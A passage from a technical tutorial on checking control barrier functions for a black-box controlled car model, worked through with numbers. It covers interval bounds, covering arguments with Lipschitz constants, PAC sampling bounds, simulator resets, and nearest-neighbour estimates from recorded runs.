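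They then bound the motion by taking the estimate at the centre of the cell and using the Jacobian to calculate how far each component could rise or fall between there and the edge. They widen these ranges slightly to allow for what the estimates leave out. Finally, they multiply the ranges for the gradient by those for the motion and add the products. The cell passes if the lower end of the resulting range is positive.

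In the cell centred on (1, 0) that extends 0.05 in each direction, B ranges from about −0.16 to 0.14, so the cell needs checking. B is a simple formula in this example, so bounding its gradient requires no network analysis. The gradient's first component lies between −2.15 and −1.85, and the second between −1.15 and −0.85.

The three simulated steps put e′ between −0.12 and 0.08 and b′ between −2.26 and −1.67. Suppose the verifier widens both ranges by 0.1 at each end. The lowest possible product is then −2.15 × 0.18 = −0.39 for the first component and 0.85 × 1.57 = 1.33 for the second. Their sum is 0.94, so the cell passes.

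The true minimum of the Lie derivative in this cell is 1.63. The gap between this and the interval's lower end comes partly from the deliberate widening and partly from interval arithmetic, which combines the worst gradient with the worst motion even if they occur in different corners. The error from interval arithmetic grows quickly with cell size. For a cell that extends 0.2 in each direction, the lower end is −0.72 even with the exact dynamics and no widening, although the Lie derivative never falls below 0.88 there. A cell can therefore fail the check without containing a violation. The verifier can split a failed cell and check the pieces, which takes more simulated steps.

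### Why this is not a full proof

The ranges for the gradient of B are rigorous, but those for the motion are not. Qin and colleagues assume that two second-order effects are small enough for the widening to cover: the curvature of the dynamics across the cell, which a single Jacobian can't capture, and the change in the motion during the time step.

In the example, the widening of 0.1 is enough because the second derivative of the state with respect to time has a length of at most about 10 in this cell, and multiplying this by the time step of 0.01 gives 0.1. But the bound of 10 came from the equations. Without them, the verifier has to assume a bound, and can then claim only that every state in the cell has a positive Lie derivative if the assumed bound is large enough.

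Suppose the true dynamics have an extra bump in b′ that is zero at all three starting states. A quadratic bump would need a second derivative of nearly 770 to make the Lie derivative negative at the cell's corner (0.95, −0.05). A tyre rolling on smooth asphalt is unlikely to produce a second derivative that large, but a wheel touching a kerb might, and the bump would not show up in the three samples.

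The controller can cause a similar problem. Qin and colleagues' controllers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their slope jumps at zero, so the Jacobian of the closed loop can jump inside a cell, and a sample on one side of the jump doesn't measure the slope on the other. Because the verifier has the controller's weights, she can bound its action over the cell by interval propagation, as with B, instead of relying on samples. She then uses single steps only to estimate how the car responds to changes in state and action, which takes one extra step for each component of the action.

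When the equations for the dynamics are known, the same kind of check becomes a proof. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, also approximate the dynamics in each cell by a value and a Jacobian, but they calculate a certified limit on the remainder. Their bounds vary linearly across the cell, which makes them tighter than fixed ranges. They also run the opposite test, which can prove that a cell contains a violation, and split a cell only if neither test succeeds.

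They fully verified all six of their benchmark networks. The first two took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas. The hardest required about 36 minutes and three million cells. If the dynamics have no explicit formula, their method can use a local Lipschitz constant instead, but someone must still supply a valid one.

### Signs of trouble

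Halving Δt is the best general check on an estimate. In a smooth system without noise, each halving shifts the estimate about half as much as the one before. If the shifts stop shrinking, either noise dominates the estimate or the motion is not smooth.

Contact is a common cause. Suppose a wheel hits a kerb and the simulator instantly turns the car by 0.02 radians, making b jump by 0.1. This jump adds 2 to the estimate of b′ with a step of 0.05 seconds, 10 with a step of 0.01 and 100 with a step of 0.001. The estimates do not converge as the step shrinks because the motion has no finite rate of change at that state. The Lipschitz assumption also fails there, so the verifier has to treat the impact as a separate jump and check where it puts the car.

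Friction causes a subtler problem. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter explains that the standard Coulomb friction model is not well defined in continuous time if contacts are perfectly hard, which is one reason many simulators update velocities in discrete steps. MuJoCo makes contacts slightly soft and defines its forces in continuous time, so the estimates should converge as Δt shrinks, but only once Δt is short compared with the time a contact force takes to build up.

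Chilakamarri and colleagues encountered sudden changes of this kind with a simulated four-legged robot. In the stricter of their two tests, the version of their method that had been so accurate for the bicycle classed 34% of the robot's state space as potentially unsafe, while a version that first fitted a neural network to the one-step estimates classed only 8% that way. They attribute the network's advantage to smoothing out abrupt changes. The smoothing was acceptable because they tested the final result separately on complete runs. A verifier who smoothed her estimates before checking a barrier function might remove from them the push that sends the robot across the boundary.

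The last warning sign is that the real system holds each action for longer than Δt. The estimates of 1.82 and 1.96 assume that the controller keeps adjusting the steering during the step. If the simulator holds the first action instead, the estimate with Δt = 0.05 becomes 1.99 by the shorter route and 2.20 by the longer one. These differences vanish as Δt shrinks, but a more serious difference remains.

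Suppose the deployed controller computes a new action every 0.1 seconds. At (1, 0) it turns the car right at 0.4 radians per second. Just before the next update the car is at (0.98, −0.20), where a fresh action would turn it right at 0.23 radians per second. A single simulated step from that state with a fresh action gives b′ = −1.16, but a car that drove there from (1, 0) is still applying the old action and has b′ = −2. The two values differ because the age of the action is a hidden state, and no choice of Δt removes it.

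One solution is to allow for actions chosen from an earlier state. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) bounds how far the true state can drift from the last sampled one, and this bound grows with the sampling period. The verifier could then check the Lie derivative for every action the controller might have chosen at a state within that distance.

Alternatively, she can simulate one full control period and use the discrete-time barrier condition. The simulated step then gives the dynamics directly, so she doesn't need to divide by Δt and has no time-step error. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that collects data in this form, recording the system's state one step and k steps after each chosen state. But the discrete-time condition requires her to check the whole safe set instead of only the boundary,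 and the proof covers only the moments when the controller updates. To rule out the car briefly leaving the safe set between updates, she again needs a limit on how far it can move in 0.1 seconds.

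## How many single steps cover the whole boundary

To claim anything about untested boundary states, the verifier needs a bound on how much the Lie derivative can differ between a tested state and its neighbours.

### The covering argument

Let K be such a limit, so that the Lie derivatives at two boundary states never differ by more than K times the distance between them. If a simulated step gives a Lie derivative of v at one state, the Lie derivative at any boundary state a distance d away is at least v − Kd, which is positive when d is less than v/K. So if every boundary state lies within r of some sample, and the Lie derivative at every sample is above Kr, the barrier condition holds on the whole boundary.

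Robey, Hu and colleagues used this argument in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) to prove that barrier functions learned from an expert's recorded runs were valid. They require a margin at every sample and a spacing between samples no larger than that margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. They knew the equations of motion, so they could check each sample with a calculation instead of a simulated step.

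For the small car, the Lie derivative is 2e² + 4eb + 6b². Its gradient is at most 13.66 times as long as the state's distance from the origin, and the farthest boundary states, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are 1.41 from the origin, so K is at most 19.3. The smallest Lie derivative on the boundary is 1.69, so r must be below 1.69/19.3, or about 0.0876. The ellipse is about 7.13 long and each start covers a distance r on either side, so 41 evenly spaced starts are enough.

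The verifier doesn't know the figure of 1.69 in advance. She has to choose a spacing, take the readings and check whether the smallest one exceeds Kr. If it doesn't, she adds samples only where they are needed. A reading of 2 at (1, 0) covers everything within 0.10, while a reading of 4 at (0.58, 0.58) covers everything within 0.21. With the best possible placement, about 22 starts would cover the whole boundary.

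She doesn't know the formula behind K = 19.3 either. But the Lie derivative is the product of B's gradient and the motion, so it can change only if the gradient or the motion changes. This gives K ≤ G·L + M·H, with the same four constants as in Yu and colleagues' bound on the time-step error. For the small car, this upper bound is 25.3. She must also subtract the possible time-step error, 0.57 for a step of 0.01 seconds, from each reading.

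| What the verifier uses | K | Evenly spaced starts |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rate of change along the ellipse | 5.66 | 12 |
| The bound from the formula for the Lie derivative | 19.3 | 41 |
| Only the constants G, L, M and H | 25.3 | 54 |
| The same constants, with an allowance for time-step error | 25.3 | 82 |

Because she doesn't know the equations, she has to do about seven times as much work. With two state variables this hardly matters, since 82 simulated steps take a fraction of a second.

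### More state variables

With n state variables, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, and the number of samples needed to cover it grows exponentially with n. A box 2.31 wide in every direction, the same width as the ellipse, can illustrate this growth, with r kept at 0.0876. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives the required grid spacing in n dimensions as 2r/√n. The spacing includes √n because the corners of a grid cell are √n times as far from its centre as its sides are.

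| State variables | Starts to cover the box's surface | Starts to cover the whole box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 361 |
| 3 | 2,166 | 12,167 |
| 4 | 97,336 | 531,441 |
| 6 | about 292 million | about 1.3 billion |

The last column is for discrete-time systems, for which checking the boundary alone isn't enough.

A car model with sideways slip, yaw rate and a steering motor already has about six variables. At a millisecond per simulated step, covering the surface of the six-dimensional box would take more than three days.

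If the margin (the smallest Lie derivative) halves, r halves too, so a one-dimensional boundary needs twice as many samples and a five-dimensional one needs 32 times as many. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz proved a related result for maximizing an unknown Lipschitz function of d variables and certifying that the answer is within ε of the maximum. The number of evaluations needed is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(gap + ε)^d, where the gap at each point is how far the function lies below its maximum. Points where the function is close to its maximum contribute most of this integral, just as boundary states with a Lie derivative close to zero account for most of the verifier's samples.

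Knowing more about the system can reduce the number of steps needed. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies systems in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any component of the next state. Traffic networks often have this property, because more cars on one stretch of road don't lead to fewer cars on the next. In such a system, the next state from the top corner of a box is an upper limit for the next state from anywhere in the box. A query at that corner can therefore replace a dense grid of queries, provided "unsafe" means that some quantity is too high.

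They compared this with a method based on Lipschitz constants, using a population model of adjustable size. With two state variables, the Lipschitz method took a million samples and theirs took 9. With 50 variables, the Lipschitz method would have needed at least on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples and ran out of memory, while theirs needed 57. They also certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables from 151,001 samples.

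The small car isn't monotone, because moving it to the left makes the controller turn it further to the right. Controllers that correct errors this way tend to break monotonicity. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this requires separating the influences that raise each variable from those that lower it, which is hard to do for a black box.

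### Fitting the barrier function to the samples

So far B has been given. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) builds a barrier function from the samples. The paper covers discrete-time systems, and its barrier function W is at most zero on the safe side.

Each sample is a state together with the state one step later. In two dimensions, the sampled states become the corners of a mesh of triangles, and W is linear on each triangle. An optimiser then chooses the value of W at every corner so that

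W(x⁺) − γW(x) + b·L·c < 0,

where x is the corner, x⁺ is the state after it and γ is a non-negative number that the optimiser picks for each triangle. Without the last term, this would mean that a corner with W ≤ 0 moves to another state with W ≤ 0. The last term extends the claim to the rest of the triangle. Here c is the triangle's longest side, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and b is the steepest slope of W. A state inside the triangle moves to within L·c of where the corners suggest, and over that distance W changes by at most b·L·c.

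Their first example, a linear system with two state variables, took 441 samples. A nonlinear one took 10,201, on a grid with a spacing of 0.02. With L = 4.05, the proof for the nonlinear system still has to allow for an error of 0.11 in the next state, in a region only 2 units wide. Adding a control input to the linear system and trying 21 values of it at each state increased that system's total to 9,261 samples.

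They also tried starting the linear example from a coarse grid and adding samples where the condition was hardest to satisfy and along the edge of the safe set. This ended with 453 samples, no fewer than the uniform grid, although most of the added samples were near the edge, where they are useful.

The guarantee is deterministic, but it needs an upper bound on L. It also fails for any set with a boundary state that moves to another boundary state, because the term b·L·c is always positive and such a state has no margin to offset it. The examples all have two state variables, and standard mesh-building methods become difficult beyond about six.

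### Fewer samples in the interior

In a discrete-time check, the samples needn't be equally dense everywhere. A state deep inside the safe set would have to travel a long way in one step to get out, so a rough idea of its next state is enough. Mulagaleti and Del Prete turn this into a formula. They also put the low values on the safe side, and they divide the safe set into bands according to the value of their barrier function h. If every sample satisfies the condition with a margin δ, the samples in a band may be as far from the other states there as

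(δ + (ᾱ − α)|h|) / (L_h·L_f + (1 − ᾱ)L_h).

L_h and L_f are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of h and of the closed loop, and |h| is taken at the band's outer edge. α is the decay rate in the condition tested at the samples, and ᾱ is the decay rate in the weaker condition that then holds everywhere. A larger |h| means a deeper band and a larger permitted distance.

Their example has two state variables and a neural network for h. With ᾱ = 0.8, the formula allows a distance of about 0.004 next to the boundary and about 0.06 in the innermost band. Using 11 bands reduced the number of samples from 2,064,837 to 111,581. With ᾱ = 0.4 and 32 bands, the number fell from 2,788,210 to 273,676. Even with these savings, the check takes over a hundred thousand steps for a two-dimensional system, and Mulagaleti and Del Prete acknowledge that their bound for random samples grows exponentially with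 dimension.

The paper's example also has a weakness that is common in this field. The formula requires an upper bound on L_f. For this, the paper suggests a simple estimate, the largest slope over many sampled pairs of states, but describes it as a lower bound.

### Why data underestimate a Lipschitz constant

The smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the largest slope over all pairs of states, where a pair's slope is the difference in motion between the two states divided by the distance between them. A data set contains only some of the pairs, so its largest slope can't be higher than this constant and is usually lower.

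The three starts that gave the car's Jacobian, (1, 0), (1.05, 0) and (1, 0.05), form three pairs. With exact measurements, their slopes are 2, 4.47 and 2. The largest is 7% below the true constant of 4.83 because the motion changes fastest in a direction that none of the pairs follows. That error is harmless here, but if the road had a strip of gravel narrower than the gap between samples, every pair might miss it, and the estimate could be wrong by any factor.

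An underestimate is the dangerous kind of error, since it makes each sample appear to cover more of the boundary than it does. (Measurement noise can cause the opposite error when two sampled states are very close together.)

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that data cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless every point has been sampled. For a noisy simulator, Keslin shows how to compute a lower confidence bound that approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows. Lowering the required confidence raises this bound and makes it more likely to exceed the true constant, but never guarantees that it will.

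Some methods extrapolate beyond the slopes they sample. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one that draws a batch of pairs, records the largest slope and repeats this many times. The method then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the recorded slopes and uses the fitted upper end as its estimate. This estimate can be higher than every slope in the data, which is an improvement, but its accuracy still depends on the fit.

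Adding samples improves the estimate slowly, especially in high dimensions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that no pair among n random samples gives an estimate within δ of the true Lipschitz constant. In the worst case, the bound is 3·exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)), where q is the number of variables and κ depends only on q. To halve δ at the same confidence, this bound requires 8 times as many samples with two variables and 2,048 times as many with six. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also notes that the task gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

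A covering argument requires a finite Lipschitz constant L, which doesn't exist where the motion jumps. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) applies the argument to a program meant to imitate a simulated cart. If the program and the cart agree to within ε at the samples, and every state in the region lies within ρ of a sample, they differ by at most ε + 2Lρ anywhere in the region. For the cart this bound came to 0.933, which would rule out an error as large as the 4.2 caused by a wall that the program left out. But the cart's motion jumps at the wall, so the bound doesn't apply to the error that the paper is about.

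A verifier who relies on an estimated constant should therefore say so in her claim. Physical limits are a better source for the constant where they are available. For example, tyre grip limits how hard a car can turn, regardless of the data.

### Random samples

Random sampling doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, but it supports a weaker claim. Suppose that 1% of the small car's boundary, measured by length, violated the barrier condition. A random start on the boundary would miss the bad part with probability 0.99, and 1,375 independent starts would all miss it with probability just under one in a million. So if all 1,375 pass, the verifier can claim with 99.9999% confidence that at most 1% of the boundary is bad. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, and it takes the same number of samples for a hundred state variables as for two.

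The calculation assumes that she chose B before drawing the samples. If she fits B to the samples, she may get a function that satisfies the condition at those states and few others, and the more coefficients she can adjust, the easier this is. The scenario bound corrects for it. With m adjustable coefficients, a permitted fraction α of violations and a probability β of being misled by the samples,

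N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m)

samples are enough. For α = 0.01, β = 0.000001 and m = 20, this is 200 × (13.82 + 20), which rounds up to 6,764. Greater confidence is cheap, since reducing β to one in a million million adds only 2,763 samples. Halving α doubles the total.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* uses this bound for systems with random disturbances. The method guarantees that, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the system stays in the set at the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂. The simplest version sets α in the scenario bound to the product of α₁ and α₂ and uses one extra coefficient to measure how far the condition falls short. With α₁ and α₂ both at 5%, the examples used from 15,053 samples for two state variables to 114,253 for seven.

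Unless the verifier chooses a simpler form for the barrier function B, these sample counts grow exponentially with the number of state variables, though much more slowly than for a grid. The dimension doesn't appear in the bound, and the paper concludes that its methods should in theory scale well, but B is a polynomial with a term for every combination of variables, so n variables give 2ⁿ coefficients. With 20 variables, there would be about a million coefficients and more than 800 million samples.

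The scenario bound also requires the fitting problem to be convex, which rules out most neural networks. For those networks, the paper gives a bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can fit. A VC dimension of 20 would raise the number of samples from 6,764 to about 90,500, and networks of useful size usually have a far higher VC dimension.

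### Where the remaining 1% can be

Suppose the verifier samples the inside of the ellipse instead of its boundary and shows that the discrete-time condition holds for 99% of the area. The remaining 1% could be a thin rim just inside the boundary, where B is below 0.01. This rim is about 6 millimetres wide at the car's greatest distance from the path. The 99% guarantee could therefore be true even if the condition fails at every state next to the boundary.

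With more state variables, more of the set's volume lies near its boundary. The outermost 1% of the radius holds 2% of the volume in two dimensions and nearly 10% in ten, so random samples land there more often. But a thinner rim can still surround the whole set and hold only 1% of its volume.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification* defends volume as the measure because, when nothing is known about the system, a uniform distribution treats all states as equally important. Volume also measures the safe set itself rather than the states the system visits, so the figure stays valid if the system's behavior changes. The theorems hold for any other distribution too, as long as the samples come from it. The paper proposes applying the guarantee again at every step, arguing that the current state is probably one from which the next step is safe.

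The last point doesn't follow from the others. The current state is probably good only if the system visits states roughly in proportion to volume, and a controller that lets the system drift outwards would take every run into the rim. Even if each step landed on a fresh random state, the chance of 100 steps without a bad one would be only 37%. The paper does say that it can't guarantee safety for every possible run.

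One of the paper's examples shows how much the guarantee can leave out. Some disturbances push the system out of the safe set, so a method that used the system's equations could not find a barrier function that held for all disturbances. Both sampling methods that the paper tried instead issued a guarantee. These guarantees weren't wrong, because the bad disturbances are so rare that none of a billion further simulated steps left the set. But this kind of certificate is not enough for a verifier who wants to exclude rare events.

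A verifier who can set any state can avoid the rim problem by sampling from the boundary, as in the calculation with 1,375 starts. The bad part of the boundary is then at most 0.07 long, but a run could still escape through it. Ruling that out again requires a Lipschitz constant. Mulagaleti and Del Prete do this for random samples by noting that a bad region with a small volume can't contain a large ball, so every bad state has a good one nearby.

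### The resets these methods need

The covering argument works however the car reached the sampled states, as long as every boundary state is close enough to a sampled state. With arbitrary resets, the verifier sets the car to each of the 41 states directly. With handovers, she needs at least 41 runs, and in practice more, because she can't aim the crossings exactly and a single gap that is too wide leaves the proof incomplete.

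Strong and colleagues accept steps cut out of longer runs, so their method doesn't strictly need resets. But where the controller seldom goes, the samples are sparse, so the triangles are large and the term b·L·c becomes too big for the condition to hold. Their adaptive version chooses where to sample next, so it needs arbitrary resets. The method of Mulagaleti and Del Prete also needs them in practice, because it requires the most samples near the boundary, where a good controller produces the fewest. Alavi and colleagues assume a simulator that accepts any state and any input.

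Random sampling needs independent draws from a distribution the verifier has chosen. If that distribution is uniform over the safe set, sampling again requires arbitrary resets. Successive states of one run can't replace independent draws because each state depends on the one before. If the verifier draws from the permitted starting states instead, the theorem still holds, but the 99% then refers to those states.

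The second method in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* also needs repeated resets to the same state, because it tries many disturbances from each one. With two state variables, it used 3,764 states and 45 disturbances per state. That is fewer states than the simplest version used, but about eleven times as many simulated steps. A simulator that can save and restore states can provide these resets, but if the saved copy includes the random number generator, all 45 repeats will be identical unless the verifier reseeds the generator each time.

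## Estimating the dynamics from the nearest recorded state

The verifier can record runs on nearly all systems, but she can start a run on the boundary in only a few. She can instead find the recorded state closest to a boundary state and assume that the system moves in almost the same way at both. The Lipschitz constant of the closed loop limits the error of this nearest-neighbour estimate.

### The procedure

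1. Store every step of every run as a record that contains the state, the action, the next state and the length of the step. Note which controller was driving, and keep any other variables that the simulator reports.
2. Scale the coordinates so that a difference of one unit matters about equally in each.
3. For a boundary state a, find the record whose state r is closest to a.
4. Divide the change in state during that step by the length of the step.
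5. Multiply the result by the gradient of B at a.

Suppose the recorded state closest to (1, 0) is (0.9, 0). The small car's motion there is (0, −1.8), and the gradient of B at (1, 0) is (−2, −1), so the estimated Lie derivative is 1.8, compared with a true value of 2.

In the last step, the verifier should use B's gradient at the boundary state, which she can compute exactly. Using the rate at which B rose in the recording, which is 1.62 at (0.9, 0), would add an avoidable error because B's gradient also differs between the two states.

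With millions of records, comparing each boundary state with every record is slow. Approximate search methods are much faster but sometimes return a record that isn't quite the closest. The error bound is still valid as long as it is calculated from the actual distance to the returned record.

### The error bound

The true Lie derivative at a is the estimate plus a correction:

∇B(a) · f(a) = ∇B(a) · f(r) + ∇B(a) · (f(a) − f(r)),

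where f now stands for the closed-loop motion. The correction can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the length of f(a) − f(r). If L is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop and d is the distance between a and r, the length of f(a) − f(r) is at most L·d. So the error of the estimate is at most

|∇B(a)| · L · d.

At (1, 0), the gradient has length 2.24 and L is 4.83, so the bound is about 10.8·d.

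| Nearest record | Distance | Estimate | Error bound | Sign settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.08 | yes |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.16 | no |

From the record at (0.9, 0), the verifier can conclude that the Lie derivative at (1, 0) is at least 0.72. The record at (0.8, 0) bounds it only between −0.56 and 3.76, which isn't evidence of a violation. To prove a violation, she would need a negative estimate whose magnitude exceeds its error bound.

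The actual errors were 0.2 and 0.4. The bound is much larger because it assumes that the motion changes as fast as it can between the two states, and that the change points directly against the gradient.

Data from a handover can also be close enough. In the handover described earlier, a second controller drove the car to (1.18, 0) before the tested controller took over. The first record after the tested controller took over gives an estimate of 2.36 for (1, 0), with an error bound of 1.94. This time the estimate is too high, because the car moves faster when it is farther from the path.

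Recordings have a fixed time step, which the verifier can't shorten afterwards. But the change in state divided by the step is the average of the motion at all the states the car passed through, so she can allow for the step by measuring d from the farthest of these states. For short steps, this is usually the state at the start or end of the step. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the car that started at (0.9, 0) ends the step 0.132 from (1, 0). This raises the error bound from 1.08 to 1.43, which is below the estimate of 1.80, so the record is still close enough.

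### Units

The bound depends on the units of the state. If the verifier had left the heading error in radians instead of multiplying it by five, the record at (0.9, 0) would still be 0.1 away from (1, 0), but the factor in the bound would be 58 instead of 10.8. The error bound would then be 5.8, which is useless for an estimate of 1.8.

Without scaling the coordinates, she might also pick the wrong record. A record of the car one metre to the left of the path with a heading error of 0.09 radians seems closer to (1, 0) than the record at (0.9, 0) does, since 0.09 is less than 0.1. In the scaled coordinates, however, it is 0.45 away, and its error bound is 4.9.

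A common sign of bad scaling is that the nearest records agree closely in one coordinate but vary widely in another. Dividing each coordinate by its typical range helps, but a coordinate with a small range can still have a large effect on the motion.

If the verifier can justify a separate Lipschitz constant for each coordinate, she can avoid the problem. The small car's motion changes by 2 per unit of e and by 4.47 per unit of b. She can multiply each coordinate's difference by its own constant, add the results and choose the record with the smallest total. The record at (0.8, 0) then has an error bound of 0.89, which is small enough to determine the sign.

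### Data from another controller

A record made under another controller shows how the system moves under that controller's action. In *Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning based on the Synthesis of Artificial Trajectories*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues therefore search for the record that is closest in both state and action. A verifier would look for a record whose state is close to a and whose action is close to g(a), the action the tested controller would choose at a. The recorded action can come from any controller.

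The error bound then needs one Lipschitz constant for the state and one for the action. The small car's motion changes by at most 2 per unit change in state if the action stays the same, and by at most 5 per radian per second of change in turning rate if the state stays the same. The state constant is much smaller than the closed-loop constant of 4.83, which also includes the controller's reactions. The verifier doesn't need to bound those reactions because she can compute them herself.

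This makes deliberate experiments very useful. At the boundary state (1, 0), the tested controller turns the car right at 0.4 radians per second. Suppose the verifier drives the car to (0.6, 0), which is 0.4 away, and applies that action for one step. The estimate for (1, 0) is 2, and its error bound is 2.24 × 2 × 0.4, or 1.79. Because the bound is smaller than the estimate, the true value at (1, 0) must be positive.

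She can do the same for (1.12, −0.30), where the Lie derivative is smallest. A record at (0.75, −0.30) with the right action gives an estimate of about 1.7 and an error bound of about 1.5. Unlike (1.12, −0.30) itself, both substitute states can be reached from the permitted starts without leaving the safe set, which matters on a real road. But the method depends on the two constants, and she has to get them from a source other than the equations.

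Fonteneau and colleagues join recorded steps into artificial trajectories to estimate how much reward an untried controller would collect. At each join, the next record starts slightly away from where the last one ended, and later steps can magnify the gap. In their 15-step test problem, the formula for the worst-case bias multiplies the gap between records by about 490,000 times the reward function's Lipschitz constant. A barrier function avoids this because its condition involves only the motion at one instant, so the verifier never has to join records.

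### Using several records

So far the verifier has used one record for each boundary state. The simplest way to use more is to average the estimates from the k nearest records. If there is a second record at (1.11, 0), it gives an estimate of 2.22 for (1, 0), and averaging this with the first record's estimate of 1.80 gives 2.01.

Averaging the estimates from several records gives a value closer to the true Lie derivative, but it doesn't help with the proof. Each record's estimate minus its error bound is a lower limit on the Lie derivative. Averaging the estimates also averages these limits, and the average can't be higher than the highest of them.

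Lipschitz interpolation keeps the best limits instead. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, note that control engineers also know the method as nonlinear set membership or kinky inference. Let vᵢ be the estimate from record i and dᵢ its distance from a. The Lie derivative at a then lies between

max (vᵢ − |∇B(a)|·L·dᵢ) and min (vᵢ + |∇B(a)|·L·dᵢ),

where the maximum and minimum run over all records.

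| Record | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | 1.80 | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| (1.11, 0) | 2.22 | 1.03 | 3.41 |
| Lipschitz interpolation | 1.96 | 1.03 | 2.88 |

The better lower limit comes from the farther record, so a verifier who looked only at the nearest record would miss it. The method's estimate, 1.96, is the midpoint between the two limits, but the barrier condition depends only on the lower limit.

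If L is too large, the limits are still valid but move apart. Doubling L in this example lowers the lower limit to −0.16, so the sign is no longer certain. The midpoint also changes, from 1.96 to 1.90, and with four times the true L it is 1.80, the same as the nearest-neighbour estimate. Maddalena and Jones (2020), in *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates*, proved that, in general, the midpoint equals the nearest record's value over more and more of the state space as L grows. Adding a generous safety factor to L therefore produces a nearest-neighbour estimate with very wide limits. But if L is too small, the limits may be wrong, and data alone can't rule that out.

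Strong and colleagues instead compare the motion inside each triangle of their mesh with a weighted average of the recorded motions at its corners. On the line between (0.9, 0) and (1.11, 0), this average is exactly 2 at (1, 0), because the car's equations are linear. But their error term uses the triangle's longest side. Even if that were only the 0.21 between these two records, the error term would be 10.8 × 0.21, or 2.27, which is worse than the bound from either record. The boundary state also has to lie between the records, and records that all come from a good controller usually lie on one side of it.

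### Noise

Measurement noise can make the lower limit from Lipschitz interpolation too high, because the limit is a maximum over many records and tends to come from one whose noise pushed the estimate up. Huang and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a known bound on the noise from the lower limit and adds it to the upper one. Verification requires this version, but the simpler one is good enough for the midpoint, since the noise pushes the two limits in opposite directions.

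Averaging is more useful here, because independent errors partly cancel. But the nearest records are often successive steps of one run, and averaging ten of those gives the same result as one step that lasts ten times as long, because the readings in between cancel. The verifier faces the same compromise between noise and step length as with a single simulated step. She needs records from different runs to get independent evidence.

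Huang and colleagues also prove that the midpoint converges to the true function everywhere if L is large enough and the records become dense throughout the region. This result is useful if one can choose where to sample, but a good controller's own runs never become dense near the boundary.

### Records that disagree

Two records are inconsistent if their states are a distance d apart but their motions differ by more than L·d plus the effect of noise. The verifier can check every pair of neighbours for such inconsistencies before she estimates anything.

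At the handover, the last record under the second controller and the first under the tested one are both at (1.18, 0), but b falls at a rate of 1 in the first record and 2.36 in the second. No Lipschitz constant allows two different motions at the same state. The motions differ because the actions were different, and the contradiction disappears when the verifier includes the action in the search.

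A method from *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) can measure the disagreement. It finds the smallest noise bound that keeps the upper limit above the lower one at every recorded state, then increases it slightly for safety. For the two handover records, this noise bound would be at least 0.68. If the verifier expects errors of about 0.05, she should look for another cause of the disagreement.

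If the actions match, the cause may be an underestimated L, a jump in the motion or a hidden state. Fonteneau and colleagues assume that, given the state and action, the disturbance in one step doesn't depend on earlier disturbances. A lagging steering motor or a worn tyre breaks this assumption. To check for a hidden state, one can colour the disagreeing records by run, time since the start and previous action. If the colours form separate groups, the state is missing a variable.

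Treating the whole disagreement as noise and widening the limits to cover it works only if the records contain the most extreme values of the hidden variable. The procedure does not ensure that they do.

Agreement between records can also mislead. If every run approaches the boundary the same way, the steering motor will be in nearly the same condition each time. The records will then match closely, but they won't show how the car moves when it reaches the same position with the motor turning the other way.

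### Regions without records

The nearest-neighbour method always returns an estimate, even if the nearest record is far away. With only the runs from the permitted starts, the closest record to (1, 0) is at (0.3, 0). The estimate is 0.6, which is positive and looks plausible, but its error bound is 7.6.

Using the nearest record can also produce a false alarm. At the boundary state (0, 1), the car is on the path but points about 11 degrees to the left. The closest record is near (−0.19, 0.11), where the car is slightly to the right of the path and gently returning to it. The estimated Lie derivative is about −0.1, while the true value is 6. The estimate alone does not reveal this error, so the verifier should always report the distance to the nearest record with it. A map of the boundary coloured by this distance shows where she has no evidence.

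Moving the safe set's boundary towards the data is an alternative to collecting data nearer the boundary. Robey and colleagues surround each recorded state with a small ball and require the whole safe set to lie inside the union of these balls. They force the barrier function to be negative in a thin layer around this union, which requires sample points in the layer but no recordings of the motion there.

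For the small car, this doesn't work with an ellipse. The smallest ellipse of the same shape that contains all the permitted starts passes through (0.17, 0.17), where the car is left of the path and points farther left. In the recorded runs, the tested controller never points the car away from the path. The nearest record is (0.17, 0), which gives an estimate of 0.18 with an error bound of 0.61. So at least half of the state space has no data at any scale, and the verifier needs either a differently shaped set or runs in which something else steers the car.

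### Barrier functions that leave out some variables

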